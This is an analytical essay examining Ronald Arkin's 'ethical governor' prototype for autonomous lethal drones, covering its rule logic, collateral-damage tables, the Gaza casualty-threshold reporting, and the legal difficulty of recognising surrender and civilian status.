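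The prototype's description of the rule closely follows Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which requires armies to spare religious buildings and historic monuments "as far as possible", provided that nobody is using them for military purposes. The prototype leaves out both qualifications.

A better legal objection to the real strike would have been doubt about who was in the crowd. A funeral attracts relatives and neighbours, and Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. Any civilians present would also have counted in the proportionality assessment. This question does not arise in the simulation because the robot has already identified the group as enemy soldiers.

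The prototype therefore seems to have stored this restriction in the wrong place. It labels the ban as a law of war, so an operator would read that the law forbids the attack, when the restriction came from the mission's orders. The label would also make it harder for a commander to lawfully lift the restriction, because the design makes the laws of war harder to change than the rules of engagement. This error makes the robot more cautious, but filing a legal duty as a mission order would make that duty too easy to remove.

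The rule also treats a cemetery more strictly than a hospital, although hospitals have much stronger legal protection. In the group's other published scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy close to a hospital. The strike passes the first check because the hospital rule applies only if the blast would damage the building, and the governor then looks for a release point that avoids damaging it. The landmark rule does not depend on the weapon used, so the governor would block even a strike too small to damage anything in the cemetery.

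None of the four assertions refers to a funeral, so this rule would not have protected the same soldiers if they had gathered to bury someone in an open field with no landmark on the map. The people watching the drone's video in 2006 could see that it was a funeral and consider whether that mattered, while the governor can use only what somebody has already turned into an assertion.

### What the demonstrations tested

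A real base controller would propose fewer attacks than the one in the demonstrations, but its mistakes might be harder to catch. For example, it might propose attacking a vehicle it had wrongly identified as a tank. The governor would receive the same wrong identification and have no independent way to correct it.

The group ran a series of scenarios but described only two in detail. The governor blocked the attack on the cemetery because of a prohibition, and it allowed the attack on the convoy after a search for a safer release point. Neither scenario shows one of the design's most unusual features, which is that the governor blocks even a lawful attack if nobody has ordered it. Both targets were inside approved zones and the robot had identified both confidently, so the scenarios also don't test the zone rule or show what happens near the certainty threshold.

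Arkin's final report to the army cites videos documenting the prototypes, including one of the governor, but gives no error rates and no count of how often the governor made the right decision. The group had included test scenarios in its 2007 design, before it built the software, so the people who wrote the rules already knew the scenarios. This is normal for a test of feasibility, but a test of reliability would need many scenarios written by other people, including some with wrong maps and uncertain identifications.

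### Missing evidence

The group says the prototype governor treats anything missing from the blackboard as false, which logicians call a closed-world assumption. If nobody has detected a hospital or entered it on a map, the governor therefore treats it as nonexistent.

The same assumption is safe in some parts of the algorithm and dangerous in others.

| What the robot does not know | What the governor concludes | Result |
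|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is an enemy | The robot has not identified the target | Strike blocked |
| Whether a group of vehicles is a convoy | The order to attack convoys does not apply | Strike blocked, unless another order applies |
| Whether the target is inside the approved zone | Depends on how the programmer wrote the rule | Blocked or allowed |
| Whether a hospital is within the blast | The hospital prohibition does not apply | Strike may go ahead |

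The zone rule shows how much can depend on the wording. A programmer could write it in either of these ways:

`PROHIBIT IF TargetOutsideZone`

`PROHIBIT IF NOT TargetWithinZone`

With complete information, the two versions of the rule always agree. If the robot loses its position and cannot tell where the target is, the first version allows the strike because nothing on the blackboard shows that the target is outside the zone, while the second blocks it because nothing shows that the target is inside. The group published this rule only in words, but the assertion in the cemetery scenario states that the target is inside the zone, which fits the second, safer version.

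Arkin's formal design, from the 2007 report, accounts for uncertainty about what the robot has detected. In the notation that Briggs reproduces in his slides, if the certainty of a detection is below its threshold, the response is null and the robot does nothing. This is cautious when the detection is a possible enemy, but not when it is a possible hospital, because the cautious response would then be to hold fire. The design allows a separate threshold for each class of object, so staff could set a very low one for hospitals. The robot could then treat a building with an estimated 10 per cent chance of being a hospital as one.

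A low threshold does not protect a hospital the robot has not detected at all. Arkin's rules need to cover only situations the robot can discern, so a strike that destroyed an undetected hospital could still count as ethical under his definition.

A commander who hits an unmarked clinic has not necessarily broken the law. But commanders have a duty to verify targets, so one who never checked the surrounding buildings could not defend the strike by saying they saw no hospital. The prototype uses the information the robot has, without checking whether the robot inspected the surroundings.

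The group's own format could express such a check:

`PROHIBIT IF StrikeHitsHospital OR NOT AreaCheckedForHospitals`

The governor would now block the strike until the blackboard held an assertion that the area had no unrecorded hospital. The evidence generator might post that assertion only if staff had reviewed the map within the past day and the drone's camera had covered the whole area the blast could damage. With the prototype's figures for damage to buildings, the drone would have to check about seven hectares before dropping a GBU-12, but an area smaller than many living rooms before firing a Hellfire. The GBU-12 can harm civilians within 2,000 feet, so a similar check for people would have to cover more than a square kilometre.

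This change would make the robot slower and would block some lawful strikes, especially in cities, where it is hard to see into buildings. A commander could reduce the delay by choosing smaller weapons or by having staff survey the approved zones in advance. People would still have to decide how thorough a check must be.

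## Weighing expected civilian harm against military value

A strike that breaks no prohibition and matches an order can still kill too many bystanders. A component called the collateral damage estimator therefore carries out the governor's last check, the search for a weapon and release position. "Collateral damage" is the military term for unintended harm to civilians and their property. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, published the algorithm, which in plain words is:

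```
Start with the most effective weapon for this target

REPEAT:
    FOR each release position from which this weapon would destroy the target:
        IF the position breaks a prohibition: discard it
        ELSE: estimate the harm
    Keep the position with the least harm

    IF a position remains AND its harm is acceptable for this target:
        approve this weapon and position
    ELSE IF a less effective weapon is available:
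        switch to that weapon
    ELSE:
        block the strike
```

The prototype estimates harm by drawing three circles on its map around a weapon's point of impact and adding up what falls inside them. The circles are for damage to buildings, casualties among soldiers and casualties among civilians. Their radii are invented for each weapon, and for the GBU-12 bomb they are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 feet.

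The group uses "carnage" to mean the total of damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly forces and the enemy. The report doesn't say how to weight these when adding them together, such as how many wrecked houses equal one death. The legal test doesn't count harm to enemy soldiers, and a program that tried to spare them might choose a worse position for civilians. In its account of the convoy demonstration, the group says the search compared positions by expected civilian casualties, which is closer to the legal test.

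The search also starts with the most effective weapon and accepts it as soon as one release position would cause acceptable harm. It therefore finds the least harmful position for that weapon, but never checks whether a smaller weapon would cause less harm.

### The table of acceptable harm

To decide what is acceptable, the governor uses a table to look up the target's military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the expected collateral damage.

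| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin and colleagues call these values "purely hypothetical" and needed them only to run the simulation. The table still shows what anyone setting real values would have to decide. Levels 3 and 4 have identical rows, so the extra level changes nothing. At level 5 the governor permits even the highest category of harm, which has no upper limit, so no number of civilian deaths would block the strike. The law makes no such exception, however important the target is.

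### The convoy and the taxi

In the convoy scenario, the hospital is a short distance west of the enemy vehicles, a heavily populated apartment building is to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. The governor begins its search with the GBU-12, which in the prototype's data has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy.

The hospital prohibition rules out any release position from which the blast would damage the hospital. No prohibition protects the apartment building, which the governor avoids only because hitting it would cause more harm than the table allows.

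The bomb can kill soldiers within 1,000 feet but damages buildings only within 500, so the governor can move the impact away from the buildings and still destroy the convoy. The buildings are to the west and north, so the impact has to move south or east, and the taxi is to the south. The position the governor approves leaves both buildings undamaged but could kill the people in the taxi.

The group reports that no release position could rule out civilian deaths. But under the published algorithm, the governor had checked only release positions for the GBU-12. The drone's four Hellfire missiles endanger civilians only within 20 feet, so they would probably have left the taxi unharmed. Each has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, so all four have about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if the shots are independent. A commander might reasonably reject those odds, but the duty to take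 precautions requires someone to consider them. The search also leaves out time, so the governor never evaluates waiting ten minutes for the taxi to leave.

In this scenario, the governor only combined choices the researchers had already made, and nobody weighed the lives of the people in the taxi against the value of the convoy. The researchers had given targets in the mission area a necessity level of 2 because they knew of no high-priority targets there. They had also written the table, which allows low collateral damage at level 2, and had counted the possible deaths in the taxi as low collateral damage.

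On a real mission, a staff officer would probably choose the necessity level, and somebody else might have written the table years earlier. Neither would know about the taxi. If the officer entered 5 by mistake, the apartment building would lose its protection too. The governor would still look for a position that spared the building, but if it found none, it would approve the strike. The group's report mentions two-key permission for changing the laws of war, but not for changing the table or the necessity level.

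### What the law compares

The legal test requires the anticipated military advantage to be "concrete and direct", but even then the advantage and the civilian harm have no common unit, so an attacker can't subtract one from the other. The attacker can count expected deaths, at least roughly, but the advantage might be delaying an enemy brigade by a day or depriving the enemy of an experienced commander.

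A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military advantage and civilian harm differently. It proposed judging attacks by the standard of a "reasonable military commander". This standard applies to what an officer expected before the attack, and honest officers can still disagree within a range.

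A table could still be lawful if every combination it permitted fell well inside that range. It would have some advantages over an officer's judgement, because lawyers and senior commanders could write it calmly before the fighting and every crew would apply the same standard. But its categories are coarse, and the value of a target changes. A fuel convoy may be vital the night before an offensive and almost worthless a week later, when the front has moved. Several states declared on joining Additional Protocol I that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole and not part by part, which makes it even harder to assess one target from the air.

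Headquarters could send the drone a new necessity level whenever the situation changed. A person would then judge the military advantage, while the governor would estimate the harm and look up whether that level permits it. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on a working radio link and an officer with time to revise the level. Autonomous weapons are most attractive when links are unreliable and officers have little time.

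### Sharkey's objection and the military's own numbers

Noel Sharkey argued in 2010 that no sensor can measure proportionality and that there is no known metric a machine could use to determine when suffering is disproportionate. He distinguished the "easy" problem of choosing the weapon and aim that limit the harm from the "hard" problem of deciding whether to use lethal force at all, given the harm it will cause. The prototype's search addresses the easy problem, but it has only the table for the hard one. The UN human rights office similarly questioned in 2026 whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, Anews reported.

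Defenders of the approach can reply that armed forces already use numbers for this purpose. A 2009 instruction from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out five levels of collateral damage estimation. Analysts first check whether any civilian building stands within reach of the weapons they might use. If one does, they look for a weapon, fuse or direction of attack that would keep the effects clear of it. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, if some risk remains, using tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night. Software could do most of this, and some of the steps resemble the governor's search.

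The instruction also acknowledged that the method could not account for people whose presence nobody can predict, such as those in passing cars. The taxi in the simulation was easier to account for because it was stationary and the robot had clearly identified it.

American commanders then compared the casualty estimate with a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told a US defence magazine in 2021 that the value would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), which quotes him, adds that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

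These values link permitted deaths to a target's importance, much as the prototype's table does, so Sharkey's critics are right that the military already puts numbers on this judgement. But the numbers measure only the harm. If an estimate exceeded the limit, a more senior officer had to judge whether the target justified the harm, and an estimate below the limit did not make a strike lawful. In the prototype, an estimate within the limit is enough for the governor to approve the strike.

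### The thresholds reported in Gaza

The most detailed public reporting on such limits comes from the war in Gaza, where Israel has planned strikes with the help of two computer systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, according to +972 Magazine's intelligence sources, rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be a militant. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because officers still approved the strikes, although the sources said officers often spent only a few seconds checking Lavender's suggestions.

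The systems greatly increased the number of proposed targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said a machine had produced 100 targets in one day in 2021, while the military used to produce 50 in a year, according to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). This gave officers a reason to rely on a predetermined number of acceptable deaths, which sources told +972 Magazine saved time because nobody had to weigh each case.

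Two of those sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. For battalion and brigade commanders, it sometimes authorised more than 100. The New York Times later traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, describes four levels of risk, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. The limits changed several times:

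| Period | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could approve up to 20 |
| From 5 November 2023 | More than 10 needed special permission if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat |
| By late January 2024 | More than 10 needed special permission for nearly all targets except the most senior commanders |

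A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership had loosened the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods had remained lawful.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes what the numbers meant. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, it said its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military advantage and expected collateral damage. It also called the system the newspaper had asked about "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

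The argument returned in 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. The title is an abbreviation of the Hebrew for collateral damage. One interviewee said that 20 civilians "became the benchmark" for junior members of Hamas, according to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). Another said that commanders had once approved a strike expected to kill 500. The military denies planning such a strike. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that only one interviewee in the film makes the claim.

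The military replied in October 2026 that the film had mistaken approval thresholds for permission to kill. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reported that when expected civilian deaths exceeded a threshold, a more senior commander had to approve the strike and could reject it. The military said that there had never been a threshold of 200 and that the real ones were "much lower", but it did not disclose them.

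The military's and +972 Magazine's accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. An officer told the magazine that strikes risking 20 civilians could go ahead "even without special permission", as one would expect if 20 were the threshold for involving a senior commander. The accounts disagree mainly about strikes below that threshold. The military says officers still weighed each one, while the magazine's sources say nobody did. The military's planning files might settle this, but Emily Tripp of the monitoring group Airwars told Arab News that armed forces rarely publish their estimates (*Can an Israeli film change the debate*).

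In *Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous*, Fabian quotes the Israeli military as saying that its directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. Arkin's prototype does authorise such strikes automatically, using a table of thresholds, although its governor first searches for a less harmful release position. If a military that used such thresholds heavily insists that an officer must also judge each strike, the existence of thresholds is weak support for letting a machine rely on them alone.

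Informed people also disagree about whether the Gaza strikes were lawful. US officials told the journalist Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of war, although it accepted more civilian deaths per mid-ranking target than American military tradition allows, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026). The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that using such software leads to systematic violations. Israel National News' *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, an opinion piece defending the military, rightly notes that a casualty estimate cannot show whether a strike was proportionate, because it leaves out the target's military value. For the same reason, an estimate below a threshold cannot show that a strike was lawful.

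Thresholds also change under pressure. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army lowered the limit from 15 to five after about a week, which made attacks difficult because a whole family might be at home, and then raised it again. On 8 October 2023 the high command also limited the number of civilians that all strikes in Gaza could endanger to 500 a day, and removed this limit two days later. Military officials described the daily limit as a precaution, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told The New York Times that officers might have read it as a quota. The prototype doesn't keep a running total of civilian harm, so a drone could make 50 strikes in a day that each did "low" harm.

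### How good the estimates are

A threshold for civilian harm is only as useful as the estimate compared with it. Kingsley describes how, early in the war in Gaza, Israeli officers often estimated the number of people in a building. The military divided the territory into 620 sectors and used phone signals to work out what share of each sector's population remained. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

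In November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the method would have given an estimate of about three people inside, so a limit of five deaths would not have stopped the attack. According to two surviving brothers, 52 people were there because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died. The military said it was targeting a tunnel.

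Better surveillance does not always solve the problem. In October 2023 Israel bombed several buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. According to a veteran's account, first published in Haaretz and included in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, planners expected roughly 100 people to be killed or wounded and referred the decision to the chief of staff. The veteran said the army later put the death toll at around 250.

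Casualty totals can suggest a problem with the estimates or the limits, but they can't show which. Britské listy's *Odhaleno* (2025), a Czech translation of a Guardian report, compares the 8,900 named fighters whom Israeli military intelligence listed as dead or probably dead with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health authorities counted. These figures imply that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The military called the figures incorrect without saying which ones, and both counts may be too low. A share near that size would mean that commanders often expected heavy civilian losses or often greatly underestimated them.

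A governor would shorten the delay between estimating civilian harm and striking. Israeli officers told The New York Times that hours often passed between the two, whereas the prototype recalculates whenever the base controller proposes to fire. But recalculating helps only if the robot has new information, and a drone can see a parked taxi but not 52 people on the lower floors of a house.

The group's data could not show errors in the harm estimates, because the simulation treated estimated harm as actual harm. A real governor would need someone to count the dead after each strike and correct the estimates. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets in Gaza said the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike, which left them almost no way to tell how accurate the estimation method was. The military says that several units tracked civilian harm and that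 it reviewed hundreds of incidents.

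## Recognizing surrender, wounds and civilian status

Counting the civilians near a target does little good if the target is a civilian or a soldier who has just surrendered. The governor cannot check this, because it relies on the perception system to identify the target. Arkin's group acknowledged in 2009 that "a major assumption" of the research was that robots could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war". The group believed that engineers would eventually make this possible, and built only the part of the system that comes after identification.

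The design represents each thing the robot perceives as a pair, (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is the certainty that the thing belongs to that class. Each class has a threshold, τ. Once λ reaches τ, the governor's rules use only the assertion that the robot has identified the target, so they treat a certainty that barely passes the same as one of 99.9 per cent.

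The pair is also not enough to meet the law's requirements. A perception system could correctly identify a man as an enemy soldier with 99 per cent confidence while he stands in the open with his hands up in surrender. He is still in uniform, but the law no longer allows anyone to attack him.

The published algorithm has a branch that reclassifies a surrendered or wounded target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces, but the software reaches it only after a prohibition has blocked the strike. To protect a surrendered person, it therefore needs both a rule against attacking such people and an assertion that this person has surrendered. The group printed three of its prohibitions, covering the mission's boundaries, cultural property and hospitals, and said that it used others. It described no method for detecting a raised hand or a wound. Since the prototype treats missing assertions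 as false, an undetected surrender, like an undetected hospital, would not block the strike.

### What Article 41 requires an attacker to notice

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat (out of the fight), and also anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker is therefore still to blame for missing what a careful attacker would have noticed. The lawyer Michael Cottier writes, in a commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, that no particular signal is necessary when someone is obviously out of the fight.

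Being in the enemy's power, one of the article's three conditions, is easy to see when guards are standing over a prisoner, but lawyers disagree about how far the condition extends. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, a defenceless opponent is hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms. The philosopher Wood (2025) rejects this in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that an unarmed soldier can still kill and that no amount of firepower can force him to stop fighting. The disagreement matters for a soldier caught by a drone in an open field, with no cover and no weapon that can reach it. He may already be protected under the commentary's reading, but under Wood's he has no protection until he surrenders or collapses.

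A camera can show the outward signs of surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, and allows for "any other suitable fashion". *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes how much the signs vary. A tank crew might turn the main gun away and climb out. An aircraft crew has no agreed signal, but it can announce its surrender by radio, drop its weapons or lower the landing gear. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk, which is its older meaning.

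The attacker must infer whether the person means to stop fighting, and sometimes whom he speaks for. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. Enemy fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers as they went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. The incident remains in dispute, but Jasutis and colleagues think one group may have been surrendering while another, which may not have seen the flag, was not. In that case, even a perfect flag detector could not have shown which soldiers were surrendering.

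When a person is wounded, the attacker must infer whether he can still defend himself. The prototype uses the word "wounded", which covers more people than this test and so makes the robot more restrained. Detection is difficult because a thermal camera can show a warm body lying still, but not whether the soldier is unconscious, asleep or hiding. Soldiers may lawfully attack an enemy who is asleep, but not one who is unconscious.

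How much an attacker must find out depends on his position. Under the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, a decision is judged by the information reasonably available at the time. Wood contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a man before shooting, with a fast-jet pilot, who can do neither. He would also judge autonomous weapons by their sensors and their distance from the fighting, so one with poor sensors could still be lawful in some attacks. He adds, however, that the law forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. A weapon therefore needs some minimal means of recognising the incapacitated, or its users must confine it to attacks, such as single strikes, in which it cannot hit people it has already wounded.

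This argument is sound up to a point, but it gives less latitude to small drones than to jets. A quadcopter hovering 20 metres above a trench is in a situation more like an infantryman's than a pilot's. The campaign group Article 36 points out in *Targeting people* (2019) that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not protected people. A commander who sent a drone with a bad camera when one with a good camera was available would have trouble using the poor footage as a defence. Wood himself says that a system's limitations do not excuse its users.

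### Doubt about who is a civilian

Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person be treated as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override his duty to protect his troops. Anyone who sets τ for the class "combatant" has to turn this standard into a number. A threshold of 95 per cent treats a one-in-twenty chance that the target is a civilian as too little doubt for the rule to apply.

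The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities remains a civilian and loses protection only while doing so. The ICRC has written guidance on what counts as taking part, including the case of someone who farms by day and fights by night. Members of an organised armed group who fight continuously do not regain protection between battles, so an attacker may need to know a person's history as well as what that person is doing now.

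A camera can record some forms of participation, such as a man in ordinary clothes aiming a rifle at a patrol. Other forms look like daily life. Wood lists acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to fighters and laying roadside bombs. An observer sees someone standing, talking, walking or digging, and has to infer the purpose. Carrying a weapon doesn't prove participation either, because many civilians in a failed state or a civil war carry one for their own protection.

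Wood proposes a deliberately cautious program that treats everyone without a uniform as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of participation in hostilities. It would check whether a person is armed and pointing the weapon at friendly forces or protected people. These checks would fit easily into the governor as an added condition on every attack against a person. The program would miss the lookout and the man with the phone and treat them as civilians, as the presumption in Article 50 requires if nobody has better evidence.

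Robots may be better placed than soldiers to hold fire in this way. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot does not need to invoke self-defence and should put civilian lives ahead of its own survival. A robot alone on a road can let the other side shoot first. The argument is weaker when the robot is protecting soldiers, because they bear the risk while it waits.

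Military targets are easier to recognize in a war between regular armies. The soldiers wear uniforms, and many targets are tanks, ships or radars that don't look or sound like anything civilian. Even then, some weapons misidentify targets. Wood mentions anti-tank weapons that could attack construction or farm vehicles.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow assumed for the sake of argument that robots would learn to tell military from civilian objects in some kinds of war, but argued that they would still struggle to recognize surrender, perhaps for decades. He addressed the ethical questions, not the legal ones.

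His argument is that to recognise surrender, a robot must identify what a soldier is doing as well as detect him. Sparrow suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This method might work well on a man carrying a rifle, but it would detect him equally well just after he had put the rifle down at his feet to surrender.

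Recognising surrender also depends on context, because signals differ between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. For this reason Sparrow holds that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, intends the enemy to perceive this, and intends to make it so plain that failing to perceive it would be unreasonable. People are good at reading such intentions in one another, and Sparrow thought it would be extremely hard for a machine to do this nearly as well.

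Feigned surrender makes real surrender harder to recognize. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a serious breach of the laws of war. If a robot always held fire when it saw raised hands, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles once it left. But a robot programmed to suspect a trick would kill people who were really surrendering. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fighters who pretended to surrender ambushed US Marines at least twice, according to Jasutis and colleagues, and American soldiers then became much quicker to shoot Iraqis who did not behave exactly as expected. In Sri Lanka, the head of the army said in 2001 that the Tamil Tigers hid suicide bombers among people surrendering, so few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners.

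Wood replies that the law requires no one to guess at hidden intentions, because Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so he has to make it clear. The recognised gestures also tend to leave a person unable to fight, since a man with empty raised hands cannot shoot. If he reaches for a weapon, he loses his protection, and a machine can detect that movement as well as the first gesture. Wood adds that some South Korean sentry guns reportedly already recognise several signs of surrender.

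This reply largely removes the need, at least in law, to recognise the three intentions. A governor could hold fire at every recognised gesture without judging its sincerity. Some enemies would exploit this, but the military disadvantage would fall on the side that chose to send a machine. The reply is a weaker answer to Sparrow's point about perception. A gesture that is clear to a person 50 metres away may be only a few grey pixels in the robot's image. Whether an intention to surrender is "clearly" expressed also depends on shared conventions, and a frightened conscript may wave a shirt, kneel or lie face down.

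How reliable would a robot have to be? Sparrow separates three possible standards:

- The robot does as well as soldiers actually do in war, including the careless ones.
- The robot does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check.
- The robot is nearly perfect, because surrendered soldiers have a right that nobody attack them, and a machine has no obvious upper limit on its performance.

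Arkin has defended the lowest of these standards for combatant identification in general. Sparrow doesn't choose one, but he observes that someone who judges the laws of war by the suffering they prevent should accept the lowest, while someone who sees them as duties owed to individuals should insist on at least the middle one.

He also considers four ways around the problem. A person could approve each attack, but the weapon would then need a working radio link and would no longer be autonomous. Designers could restrict the robot to attacking other machines, enemy weapons or soldiers who are firing, but this would make it much less useful militarily. Troops could carry beacons that transmit a surrender signal, but insurgents would not have them, and soldiers who lost theirs would have no way to surrender. Sparrow's preferred option is to confine such weapons to settings where surrender is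 easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as combat between aircraft or attacks on submerged submarines.

Where none of this applies, he thinks much depends on how long passes between launch and attack. He compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo, which may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders after the launch, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked the target. On a "long leash", a robot submarine might hunt for months and attack a ship without anyone having checked whether it had surrendered. Sparrow remains undecided about the second case. A low enough chance of error might justify it, but he can't shake the intuition that it is wrong to launch a weapon that may strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

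The prototype's drone falls between the two. It patrols a fixed route within approved zones, so its missions are short, but the base controller picks the targets. The governor rebuilds its evidence for every proposal, which would help it recognize late surrenders if the evidence included any sign of them.

### Surrendering to a machine that cannot take prisoners

The prototype's instruction to notify friendly forces depends on some being close by. When none are, Sparrow argues, soldiers who know that a robot cannot take them prisoner could surrender to it with nothing to lose. If nobody came to collect them within a reasonable time, they would be entitled to take up arms again. Armies might then treat every surrender to a robot as a trick, which would be disastrous for soldiers who meant it. Some writers hold that a surrender counts only if a unit is present to accept it. On that view nobody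 can surrender to a robot, and Sparrow thinks this would make it wrong to use one far from friendly forces.

The Case Matrix Network quotes Cottier as explaining that the ban on attacking people hors de combat is meant to protect them between laying down their arms and coming into the enemy's hands. If so, protection starts before anyone arrives to take custody. The US military's manual has a narrower rule, under which an offer of surrender protects a person only if the other side can feasibly accept it. In the manual's example, as Jasutis and colleagues relate it, the crew of an anti-aircraft gun raise their hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks, and the attacking crew cannot land to accept their surrender.

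An American helicopter crew faced a slower version of this in Iraq on 22 February 2007. The military's log, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, records that an Apache was pursuing two men the crew had linked to mortar fire. The men got out of their truck and tried to surrender. The crew recognised this and radioed for instructions. A military lawyer replied that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. The men appear to have driven off again. The crew fired a missile that missed, then killed both men in a shack where they had taken shelter.

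The two pilots in this case recognised the surrender and asked what to do, but they got the wrong answer. The manual's test depends on what is feasible in the circumstances, so a flat rule that nobody can surrender to an aircraft goes too far, although the surrendering men may have lost their protection later by fleeing. A governor with the correct rule would have blocked an attack while the men's hands were up, provided that its sensors detected the surrender the pilots had reported. If a lawyer had written the mistaken rule into the governor's database, the governor would have applied it to every later surrender as well.

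Soldiers have surrendered to drones. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for naval guns. In late 2022, a Ukrainian government programme called "I Want to Live", which runs a hotline for Russian soldiers, published instructions for surrendering by arranging to meet a drone and following it to Ukrainian lines.

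The best-known surrender to a drone was improvised. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The crew, watching on live video, stopped its attack and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He walked behind it across the battlefield while Russian fire landed nearby. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only flying drones and ground robots. By its account, robots carrying explosives hit a Russian shelter, and the survivors held up a sign offering to surrender when another robot approached. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian infantry.

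These cases show that soldiers can surrender to a machine when no enemy soldier is in sight, and that an army can arrange custody from a distance. They are poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because in each case people watched the video, understood an improvised gesture or a handwritten sign, and decided to hold fire. No one would have put a signal like the Bakhmut soldier's pantomime in a database beforehand.

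### A 95 per cent detector in a town of 1,000 people

Suppose a robot watches a town of 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters and the rest are civilians. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. On average, it will flag 47.5 fighters (95 per cent of 50) and 47.5 civilians (5 per cent of 950). Half the people it flags are civilians, even though the detector is right about 95 per cent of each group.

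The result depends heavily on how many fighters there are, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

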